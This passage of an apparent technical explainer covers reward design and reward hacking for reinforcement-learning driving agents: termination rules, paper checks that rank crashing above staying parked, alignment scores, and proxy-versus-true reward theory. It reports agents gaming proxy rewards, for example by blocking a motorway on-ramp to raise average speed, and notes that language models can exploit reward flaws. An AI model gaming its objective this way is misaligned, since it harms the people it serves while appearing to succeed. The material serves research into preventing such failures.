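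Some designs instead remove the benefit of ending an episode early. Several recent ones come from self-play, in which many copies of an agent share a road and learn by driving among each other. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) bases the penalty for ending early on the distance left to the goal. In the undiscounted example, a fixed penalty of 10 fails to deter crashing whenever more than 100 steps remain, but a penalty that grows with the remaining distance can match the per-step penalties the car would accumulate by driving it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) stops an offending car where it is and keeps its episode running. If the per-step penalties also continue, the car cannot avoid them by crashing.

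*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives each agent a random sensitivity to collisions between 0 and 1, and a collision ends the run only for agents at 0.5 or above. The stated reason is that a real drive stops at a collision and collects no further reward. This is a sensible model, but ending the run deters crashing only if the rest of the drive would have brought a net positive reward.

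### When surviving pays better than arriving

Positive rewards can cause the opposite fault, where the agent delays its arrival. Suppose the agent receives $s$ for every step it survives, and arriving ends the episode with a bonus $B$. Delaying arrival by one step adds $s$ to the return but reduces the discounted bonus by $(1-\gamma)B$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a bonus of 10, delaying increases the return if $s$ exceeds 0.1.

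In Delavari and colleagues' comparison of steering commands, a well-centred step earned up to 60 and arrival earned 200. On those two terms alone, the car gained up to 60 and lost 2 for each step it delayed arrival. Their rule against spending more than ten seconds below 1 km/h stops the car from parking, but not from driving at 2 km/h. A progress reward is safer in this respect because a car earns nothing from it by standing still.

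Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, observed this behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that earned a bonus for every step it stayed upright. Its job was to hop forwards, but without discounting, a standard agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. (Standing still can also protect a driving benchmark's score, which is a fault in the scoring instead of the training reward.)

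### Testing the training code for a bias

A sound reward does not help if the training program mishandles the end of an episode. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests for this. Each has three states and lasts at most ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between the first two states until time runs out, or step into the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode as soon as it can.

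One test alone can be misleading, because a program that always prolongs episodes scores perfectly on EarlyTerm+. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of nominally the same imitation method, GAIL, which learns a reward by training a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. Over 15 training runs each, two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. The learned rewards tended to be positive in the first two implementations and negative in the third.

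This matters for driving agents that learn from human demonstrations, because an implementation that favours long episodes will tend to keep the car on the road, and a reviewer could mistake this for skill learned from the human. For an agent with a hand-written reward, the pair checks only the training code, not whether the driving reward itself makes crashing worthwhile.

### Why a time limit is not a crash

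Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from there. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, a simple version moves its estimate for the previous state towards a target:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time-limit cut-off.} \end{cases}$$

No rewards follow a crash. When a time limit ends the episode, the car could have kept driving, so the target has to include $V(s')$, the estimated value of continuing.

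With $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that receives a reward of 1 per step and can stay on the track indefinitely has a value of 100 everywhere. If the program treats reaching the time limit as a crash, the target for the last step is 1, while the same position and speed earlier in the run has a target of 100. An agent that isn't told how much time is left learns a value in between, so it undervalues good driving. The error becomes more frequent as the agent improves, because better agents reach the time limit more often. Pardo and colleagues give this as the reason some of their agents stopped improving partway through training.

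*Formula RL* (Remonda, Krebs and colleagues, 2021) compared the two treatments in the racing simulator TORCS. Averaged over ten training runs, the agent reached a higher peak reward when the program included future value at the cut-off. Remonda and colleagues consider this change essential when episodes last only a few steps, such as when the agent practises a single corner. They tested one algorithm on an oval track that needs no braking, and they measured reward, so their comparison doesn't show whether the change prevents crashes.

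*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used interface between simulators and learning programs that reports the two endings, termination and truncation, as separate signals. The interface's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them, so older driving code is worth checking. MetaDrive also returns both signals, but its documentation lists the step limit alongside crashes as a reason for terminating an episode.

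Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in Towers and colleagues' example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, an agent loses nothing by crossing the line on course for a crash just beyond it. If the finish is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which takes some extra time but is safer.

When a task has a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. The agent may then drive more dangerously as time runs out. In one of their toy problems, a car in a slow queue can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a collision that ends the run. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking gives it an 80% chance of getting out and waiting gives it 50%. With two steps left, waiting first gives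 it a 90% chance and overtaking first gives it 88%. If the agent must keep driving after the cut-off, training should therefore not treat the cut-off as a deadline.

The reverse mistake, treating a crash as a cut-off, is more dangerous. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained model cars that practise without human help. After a crash, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall and driving resumes. They compared three ways of valuing what follows:

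- As a termination, the crash costs the agent all its later rewards. Honda and colleagues call this a hidden collision penalty, because the reward function does not mention it.
- As a time-out, the crash costs only the explicit penalty, as if the car recovered instantly.
- With the real recovery time, which averaged 38 steps on one simulated course, the crash also delays later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this takes away about a third of their value.

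They also tested the first and third with reward centring, which subtracts a running average from every reward to steady learning. The table gives the share of simulated test runs that ended in a collision, with 50 runs per course.

| How training valued the time after a crash | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-out | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Real recovery time | 50% | 97% | 93% |
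| Termination | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| Termination, with reward centring | 23% | 73% | 63% |
| Real recovery time, with reward centring | 3% | 30% | 33% |

Treating a crash as a time-out made every test run end in a crash. With reward centring, counting the real recovery time did much better than plain termination, but without it, plain termination led to fewer crashes on two of the three courses. Counting recovery time also assumes that the car can always recover, which is reasonable for a model car between soft barriers but not for a car on a road.

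### Learning from a passenger who stops the car

A person may also end the episode. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an observer whose dissatisfaction builds up over recent steps until they stop the car. The agent never sees the observer's reasons. It trains a small set of neural networks to predict when the observer will stop it, and uses them to estimate how much each action adds to the dissatisfaction. It then gives less weight to rewards it is unlikely to reach before being stopped.

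Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a driving game that rewards overtaking on an endless five-lane road. Five people watched recorded drives and marked where they would stop the car for "continual discomfort", producing 512 examples. A model fitted to these examples then stopped the car in place of a passenger. A standard agent scored 4.9, one with a fixed penalty for being stopped scored 7.4, and one that learned the hidden costs scored 8.3. Scores varied too much across five training runs to separate the last two. Also subtracting the estimated cost at every step raised the score to 11.8. But when the hidden rule was to avoid coins on the road, the same change lowered the score from 8.7 to 6.0.

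These scores count reward from the game, so they do not show whether passengers would have felt more comfortable. The method also depends on the sign of the rewards. In the theory, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent always loses reward when it is stopped. With a penalty at every step, the passenger's stop button, like a crash, could spare the agent further penalties, and the agent could learn to drive badly enough to make someone press it.

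### How termination rules affect learning

Stricter rules for ending episodes can slow learning. In *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist*, El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues (2016) compared four sets of rules in TORCS. All four ended an episode if the car turned sideways across the track. The first had no other rule, the second also ended the episode if the car left the track, the third if its speed fell to 5 km/h after the first 100 or so steps, and the fourth in either case. They counted the track as learned once the car completed ten laps in an episode. The agent learned fastest with no added rule, followed by the low-speed rule, the off-track rule, and both together.

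El Sallab and colleagues explain that a car that keeps going after a mistake sees more of the track in each episode. They measure learning time in episodes, which favours loose termination rules because episodes that seldom end early contain far more driving. They also warn that without termination rules, an agent may settle into getting stuck or driving off the track. Their test measures how soon the car completes its laps, so the agent that learns fastest is not necessarily the safest.

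### Choosing the rules

1. List every event that ends an episode and the reward it brings, including rules that only save computing time.
2. Work out what driving on would cost from the worst position the car is likely to meet, such as a long wait in traffic. Use the discount factor and reward per decision, and compare the result with the cheapest exit.
3. If the exit is cheaper, reward progress, make the exit penalty grow with the distance left, or let the penalties continue after the crash. Then check that arriving still beats dawdling.
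4. End the episode at a crash from which a real car could not drive on. If the agent learns too slowly, start more episodes at difficult parts of the route before relaxing this rule.
5. Treat the step limit as a cut-off and include future value there. If the deadline is real, give the agent the remaining time and look for risky driving near the end.
6. Run the training code on both EarlyTerm tests, and repeat step 2 whenever the discount factor, step length or time limit changes.
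7. Record the cause of every ending, so that a crash, an arrival and a cut-off never appear in the results simply as a short or long episode.

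## Checking the reward on paper before training

The calculation for early crashes is one case of a more general method. A reviewer imagines two drives, works out the return for each, and sees whether the better drive gets the higher return. This takes no simulator and often only a few minutes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by W. Bradley Knox and four colleagues, sets out eight checks of this kind:

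| Check | What the reviewer does | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Looks for rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome, and asks whether anything guarantees that they leave the best policy unchanged | a fault |
| 2. Preference order | Picks two drives that people would clearly rank the same way, and compares their returns | a fault |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Works out the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have equal returns, and asks whether people would accept it | a fault |
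| 4. Learnable loophole | Takes a bad habit that an agent has shown, corrects it on paper, and sees whether the return falls | a fault |
| 5. Missing attribute | Lists the outcomes that matter and looks for any that the reward leaves out | a warning |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Looks for two terms that measure the same outcome | a warning |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Asks whether the designers adjusted the reward until their agents did well | a warning |
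| 8. Incomplete description | Looks for the full reward, the discount factor, the step length and the termination rules | a warning |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily chose ten of the papers for close study and wrote to their authors for missing details. The results describe research published up to 2020, not the software in road cars.

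### Rewards for how to drive

A penalty for distance from the lane centre is a shaping reward. It steers the agent towards behaviour that usually helps, rather than scoring an outcome that matters to travellers, such as arriving, crashing or taking a long time. Of the 19 papers, 13 used shaping rewards and another two arguably did. These rewards encouraged agents to keep to the lane centre, steer straight, stay in the same lane or pass other vehicles. Each of these can be the wrong thing to do. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

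Eight of the ten closely studied papers used reward shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the reward for outcomes or guaranteed that the shaping was harmless, and only three reported the return their agents achieved.

One form of shaping does come with a guarantee. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in that score:

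$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the potential is minus the distance from the lane centre and there is no discounting, a car that drifts out by 1 metre loses 1 point of shaping reward and gets it back when it returns. Holding the centre for an hour earns nothing extra. Over a whole drive the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the last potential minus the first. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proves that for tasks without an end, this shaping never changes the ranking of drives that start from the same conditions. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential to zero at every ending, or the total will depend on where the car stopped.

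An ordinary cross-track penalty fails the shaping check because it lowers the reward at every step the car spends off-centre. Failing means only that the penalty can change which drive earns the most reward, not that it will make the driving worse. The path penalty that Subosits and colleagues added to their racing agent would also fail the check, but it made the agent faster.

### A crash halfway compared with a parked car

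The preference check works best on a pair of drives about which nobody would argue. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well and crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed faultless driving up to the crash and added up the rewards without discounting. One of the ten papers dropped out because a collision seemed impossible in its task. The other nine gave these returns:

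| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout in CARLA | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA's original driving task | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA, following turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA, choosing between planned manoeuvres | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| CARLA, following a path past traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway with overtaking | about 670 | 0 | about 1,360 |
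| Rally video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Intersection with crossing traffic | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Slow driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper's appendix prints −516, which leaves out the car's speed. The figure here includes it, as the appendix's final result does.)

Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven is for a rally game, where a crash hurts nobody. In the others, the reward for driving is much larger than the penalty for crashing. CARLA's original reward gives 1 for each metre of progress and, by Knox and colleagues' account, subtracts 0.00002 for a completely wrecked car, which equals the reward for moving 0.02 millimetres. The exact returns depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but Knox and colleagues expect the order to hold under other reasonable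 assumptions.

A reward proportional to progress also fails to distinguish between two hypothetical taxi services, one that always drops its passengers off exactly halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both make the same progress on average, so they get the same return, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels.

### From a crash penalty to a distance per crash

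Suppose a reward function gives 100 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and subtracts 100 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and loses 100, so its return is 400. A parked car gets 0. This reward wrongly ranks crashing halfway above staying parked, and the parked car ranks higher only if the crash penalty exceeds 500.

With a penalty of 10,000, a crash halfway returns −9,500, which is well below staying parked. But real driving is a gamble between arriving and crashing, so the reward also has to set a sensible price on risk. The indifference point is the crash risk $q$ at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

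$$(1-q)\times 1{,}000 + q\times(-9{,}500) = 0.$$

This gives $q \approx 0.095$, or 9.5 completed trips for every crash. The completed trips cover 95 km and the crashed trip covers 5 km, so a car that crashes once every 100 km scores no worse under this reward than one that stays parked.

The same steps work for any reward of this form. Let $\rho$ be the reward per kilometre, $L$ the length of the trip and $P$ the crash penalty. Setting the value of the gamble to zero gives

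$$\frac{1-q}{q} = \frac{P}{\rho L} - \frac{1}{2},$$

and the distance per crash is

$$D = L\left(\frac{1-q}{q} + \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{P}{\rho}.$$

The trip length cancels out, so **the accepted distance per crash is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre**. Over that distance, the car collects just enough reward to offset one crash. To require 500,000 km per crash, the designer needs a penalty of 500,000 × 100 = 50 million, or 50,000 times the reward for a completed trip.

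Discounting doesn't change the rule if the risk is spread evenly along the road, because it reduces the weight of the reward and the risk at each step equally. A penalty for staying parked changes the rule because driving then also avoids that penalty. If the penalty is 1,000 for refusing the trip and 10,000 for a crash, the break-even rate rises from one crash every 100 km to one every 47.5 km.

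Knox and colleagues made this calculation for the two rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash. The highest acceptable crash rate was one every 0.11 km under the intersection reward and one every 1.02 km under the crowd reward. For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. The crowd reward's limit was still about 2,000 times this rate. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenagers'.

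The comparison is rough because police reports miss small bumps, and the two tasks cover 20 and 40 metres of difficult driving, the second at about 5 km/h, where anyone would have a high crash rate per kilometre. These differences are probably too small to explain a factor of 2,000. The accepted distance describes the worst driving that the reward ranks above staying parked. It doesn't predict how often a trained agent will crash, because a safer driver who covers the same route earns more, and training may well find one.

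A single crash penalty also punishes a low-speed scrape as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed, as Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) object in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. The crowd reward avoids this with a penalty of $1{,}000\,(v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. The penalty is 1,500 for a collision at 1 m/s and 100,500 for one at 10 m/s.

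Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth one dollar and no other cost counted, one death every 11.6 million km would be acceptable under the rule above. The public should decide whether that is safe enough, but people can at least discuss a trade-off expressed in these terms.

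### Whether a large penalty keeps the car parked

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained agent might crash once per kilometre. With a penalty of 50 million, it would lose almost that much for every kilometre it drove, so it would correctly learn to stay parked and would get no driving practice.

Knox and colleagues reply that no fixed penalty can solve this problem, because the right amount of leniency depends on the agent's skill. With a reward of 100 per kilometre, driving beats parking for this beginner only if the crash penalty is below 100. Once the agent crashes only once every 1,000 km, it will keep driving at any penalty up to 100,000, and a penalty of 100 hardly restrains it. They recommend fixing the true penalty at the level people would accept and helping the beginner in other ways. Training could start from a policy that already drives fairly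 well, or use shaping with a guarantee. It could also start with a low crash penalty and raise it to the true value as the agent improves.

This is a good argument for defining the task separately from the aids to learning it. Knox and colleagues did not test whether agents learn well this way, and they list that as future work.

Training code can also shrink very large penalties. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a reward with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the goal. Some learning programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If a program clipped the reward in the worked example to between −1 and 1, the crash penalty would be 1, however large the designer had made it. A car moving 1 metre per step earns 0.1 per step, which clipping does not change, so the accepted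 distance per crash would fall from 500,000 km to 10 metres.

### The rally car that kept to the centre

A loophole is a bad driving habit that raises the agent's return. To test for one, the reviewer takes a drive that shows the habit, changes as little as possible to remove it, and compares the two returns. If the corrected drive has a lower return, the habit is probably a loophole. The original drive can come from an agent trained on a similar reward.

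Knox and colleagues' example comes from Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who trained an agent to play the rally game in the table above. An existing reward paid for speed in the direction of the road. With it, the car would slide along the guard rail, which cost it little because the rail runs parallel to the road. Jaritz and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance from the middle of the road:

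$$r = v\,(\cos\psi_e - |e|).$$

In a comparison on one track, this cut collisions from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre and the car's speed from 106 to 91 km/h. According to the paper, the car now "will always try to remain in the track center", so it does not take turns on the inside as a good rally driver would.

The right-angled bend from the section on cutting corners shows how the check works. The two drives compared here differ only in their line through that bend. With distances in metres, the centre line yields a reward of about 270 over 41 steps, while the widest arc yields about 86 over 32 steps. The faster line yields two thirds less reward, so the reward favours keeping to the centre line. Jaritz and colleagues also blame this habit on the agent's lack of anticipation, and they did not separate the two causes.

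The habit is a fault in a rally but not on a public road, and it would count as a success in both if measured by average cross-track error.

Jaritz and colleagues also tried a version that penalised distance only once the car had left the road. It led to the most hits of their three rewards that used distance. They suspect that its flat middle section made learning harder. But this version also gives a higher reward for the widest arc than for the centre line, as the earlier table of rewards shows, and a car that drives closer to the edge has more chances to hit something.

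### Tuning by trial and error

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the 19 papers, and they suspect that designers had already removed them through tuning. All eight teams that described how they designed their reward had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, adjusted the weights and repeated this until satisfied.

A reward tuned by trial and error on short training runs with one algorithm may fail when someone trains for longer or switches to another algorithm. The tuning also gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in any later comparison. Trial and error is still sound for tuning a shaping reward that designers keep separate from the true one, and for correcting the true reward when they learn from an agent's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they wanted.

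Knox's slides report evidence from outside driving. Of 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. In an experiment with a simple simulated creature that must find food and water, 68% of users overfitted their reward to the conditions in which they tested it. One of these users tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a particular algorithm, but submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

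Most of the experts (83%) designed their rewards by ranking situations from best to worst and giving each a number. This ignores how rewards add up over time. Amazon's centre-line reward for DeepRacer has the same form. It ranks positions on the track sensibly but favours slow laps.

The remaining warnings are easier to check. Abouelazm and colleagues name nine papers whose rewards leave out passenger comfort, so those rewards do not directly discourage hard braking. A reward would be redundant if, for example, it penalised both cross-track error and crossing the lane edge, because it would penalise the car twice for part of the same drift. Incomplete descriptions were common among the ten closely studied papers, only one of which gave its reward, discount factor, termination rules and step length in full. A reader needs all four to repeat the calculations in this section.

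### Measuring agreement with human rankings

The checks above find individual faults, but they don't measure how well a reward matches human judgement overall. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of drives, and the reviewer ranks the same pairs by return. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and $n_-$ the number on which they disagree. Let $t_r$ be the number of pairs tied only by return, and $t_h$ the number tied only by the person. Then

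$$\sigma = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{\sqrt{(n_+ + n_- + t_r)(n_+ + n_- + t_h)}}.$$

The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In the driving example, the return is 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, has an average return of 4. Most people would rather stay parked than take that gamble, but the reward ranks the gamble higher. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

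The coefficient depends heavily on which drives the person ranks. With the same four options, the worked reward with a penalty of 100 scores 0.33. With a penalty of 10,000, the gamble is worth −50 and the reward orders every pair as the person does. The score is then 1, even though a car maximizing this reward would accept a crash every 100 km. If the gamble instead has a 1% chance of crashing, its value rises to 895. People would presumably still prefer to stay parked, so the score drops to 0.67. A reviewer should therefore include gambles with crash risks close to the highest level that people would accept.

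Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps designers. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water task. The practitioners picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not, compared with 100% for the simulator's own reward. With only five or six people in each group, the size of the gap between them is very uncertain. Tuning was laborious even with the coefficient, taking 44 adjustments per person, compared with 50 without it.

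Agreement on paper is a weaker guide to what an agent will do after training. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a racing game and used the coefficient to decide which were worth training. They later tested how well the coefficient predicted which trained agent a second model would prefer. It did comfortably better than guessing only with about 100 or more ranked pairs. Their system had collected just ten pairs per round over four rounds, so the coefficient probably contributed little to their results.

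They also calculated the coefficient from the average reward per step instead of the return. This suits a long race, but it would hide much of the reward a car loses by crashing early.

Human rankings have limits too. Ten people who knew the game agreed with one another on 78.5% of the pairs that Ma and colleagues showed them, so no reward could match all of them on every pair. The rankings may also favour dangerous driving. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a method that learns a reward's weights from rankings, and tests it in the same racing game. Starting from a weight of 0.5 on collisions, the method lowered it to almost zero when the rankings favoured an aggressive style and raised it to 2.4 when they favoured a timid one.

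## Watching for reward and safety to part during training

Checking a reward function on paper covers only the drives a reviewer thinks of, and the agent may find others during training. Even if the reward passes every check, higher reward can stop meaning safer driving partway through a run, so someone has to monitor both reward and safety throughout.

### Why a proxy that works early can fail later

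At the start of training, an agent steers almost at random, and nearly every way to lower its cross-track error also keeps it on the road. Error and off-track endings therefore fall together. This correlation covers only the driving the agent has done so far, so it doesn't show that error measures safety. Once the agent can hold its lane, some of the remaining ways to lower the error make the car less safe, such as following a reference line right up to the road edge.

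Speed works the same way. Early in training, the car gets faster by no longer stalling or weaving, which also makes it safer. Later, it can get faster only by braking less before bends.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point to published training curves in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses and the proxy keeps rising. They also warn that early training results can lead designers to trust a proxy that fails later.

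### Two definitions of a hackable reward

Skalse and colleagues compare a proxy reward with the true one over a set of policies. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true return. One such pair is enough.

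On the single-turn routes in CARLA, Delavari and colleagues' Dyn-0.5 agent kept closer to the lane centre than their F-0.5 agent but reached the goal less often. Among Evans's racing agents, the faster ones completed fewer laps.

By this definition, almost every proxy is hackable. If the set includes all policies that may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank every policy identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that a return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If path error and safety weight these actions differently, some small change in driving raises one sum and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because it still allows small changes in every direction.

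Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, rewards can differ without being hackable. Ten saved checkpoints (copies of the agent from different points in training) are a finite set, so path error may never contradict safety across all ten. An eleventh checkpoint could still have lower path error than one of them and be less safe. Rewards also count as hackable whenever such a change of policy exists, even though training may never find it.

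Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a base policy, such as a human driver or a conventional controller. They call a reward $\tilde R$ a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation over the base policy's own driving:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] > 0,$$

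where $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the average rewards under the base policy and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

Here is an invented example. A reference line skims the road edge in bends, and a human driver's steps fall into three groups:

| Share of steps | Cross-track error (m) | Where the car is |
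|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | near the line, on the straights |
| 18% | 0.5 | safely inside the line, in bends |
| 2% | 1.5 | over the road edge |

The proxy reward is the negative of the cross-track error, and the true reward is −1 for each step over the edge and 0 otherwise. Their correlation in the human driver's data is 0.77. An agent then learns to stay within 0.05 m of the line everywhere, which puts its bodywork over the edge for 5% of its steps. This is reward hacking, because the average error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 m while the average true reward falls from −0.02 to −0.05. The human driver was never over the edge with a small error, so the correlation did not reflect that case.

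Early in training, an agent that hasn't yet learned to steer can look like a reward hacker, because it also has a lower true return than a human base policy. A reviewer can tell the two apart by checking whether the agent beats the base policy on the proxy. Comparing an agent with the base policy also misses one that becomes much more dangerous during training but stays slightly safer than that policy.

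### The traffic-control experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on tasks from earlier experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who deliberately trained agents on three kinds of flawed rewards. A misweighted reward has the right terms in the wrong proportions, such as too much weight on speed. A reward with an ontological error substitutes a different quantity for the one that matters, such as path error for safety. A reward with a scope error measures the right quantity over too little space or time, for example by counting collisions on only one stretch of the route.

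In the traffic task, an agent controls a few autonomous cars among many simulated human drivers. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes, and the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Both include terms for acceleration and headway, the gap to the vehicle in front. With ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But the trained agent used its cars to block a motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely, which raised the average speed, while the drivers on the ramp were stuck indefinitely.

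Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also varied their agents' capability by changing the neural network's size, how finely the agent could control its actions, the noise in its observations and the training time. More capable agents often had a higher proxy return and a lower true one. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively once its capability passed a threshold, and its true return dropped sharply. Skalse and colleagues counted five of nine settings in which optimising the proxy led to reward hacking. A reward that works in a short trial with a small network may therefore fail in the full training run, and the trial may not reveal the problem. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed detecting reward-hacking policies as a research problem and supplied several simple detectors as a starting point.

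Commute time measures service, not safety, so the experiment is evidence about crashes only by analogy.

### Keeping the agent close to familiar driving

Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a penalty for doing what the base policy rarely does should discourage blocking the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several such penalties on the traffic task, with five training runs for each. The table gives the median true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

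| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy, a standard model of human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −57.38 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations only | −2.18 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty gave a result 25 times worse than the human model. Two of the penalties shown here recovered most of the available improvement. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that did best on the true reward, but a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose it that way.

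They argue for penalising unusual situations as well as unusual actions. A driver who steers one degree too far to the right at every step takes nearly normal actions but ends up in a ditch. The difference between penalising actions alone and penalising both was small in the traffic task. In a simulation of insulin dosing, however, training with a penalty on actions alone did no better than the base policy, while penalising both cut the loss by about a third.

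Their theory says when an agent is certain to improve on the base policy. Let $g$ be the agent's gain in average proxy reward, in units of the base policy's standard deviation. Let $\chi^2$ measure how unfamiliar its driving is: take everything the agent does, average how many times more often it does each thing than the base policy, and subtract 1. The true reward must rise if

$$g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

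With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 4$, the gain has to exceed 1.2 standard deviations. With $r = 0.3$, it has to exceed 1.91. No policy with $\chi^2 = 4$ can gain more than 2, so a weak proxy leaves almost no room for safe improvement. If the agent does something the base policy never does, like the edge-skimming car in the example, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

A penalty on unfamiliar driving can also be too coarse to catch small changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a language model can exploit a flaw in its reward while barely departing from its starting behaviour. Similarly, a car that shifts half a metre towards the edge in one bend changes its driving very little overall.

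### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop the assumption that one proxy deserves trust. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With rewards scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, that worst case is

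$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

This bound is tighter than Laidlaw and colleagues' and usually guarantees a larger gain or a smaller loss. But setting either bound to zero gives the same condition on $g$, so the newer bound cannot be used to show that any additional policies are free of reward hacking.

Liu and colleagues retrained agents on the traffic task, using a different reward scale from the one in the table above. Their linear variant assumes that the true reward is some weighted sum of known terms, here speed, acceleration and headway. The worst cases below assume $r = 0.3$ and leave out situations that never arose under the base policy.

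| Method | True reward | Worst case, any reward | Worst case, known terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | 0 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty | −666 | −19,600 | −0.69 |
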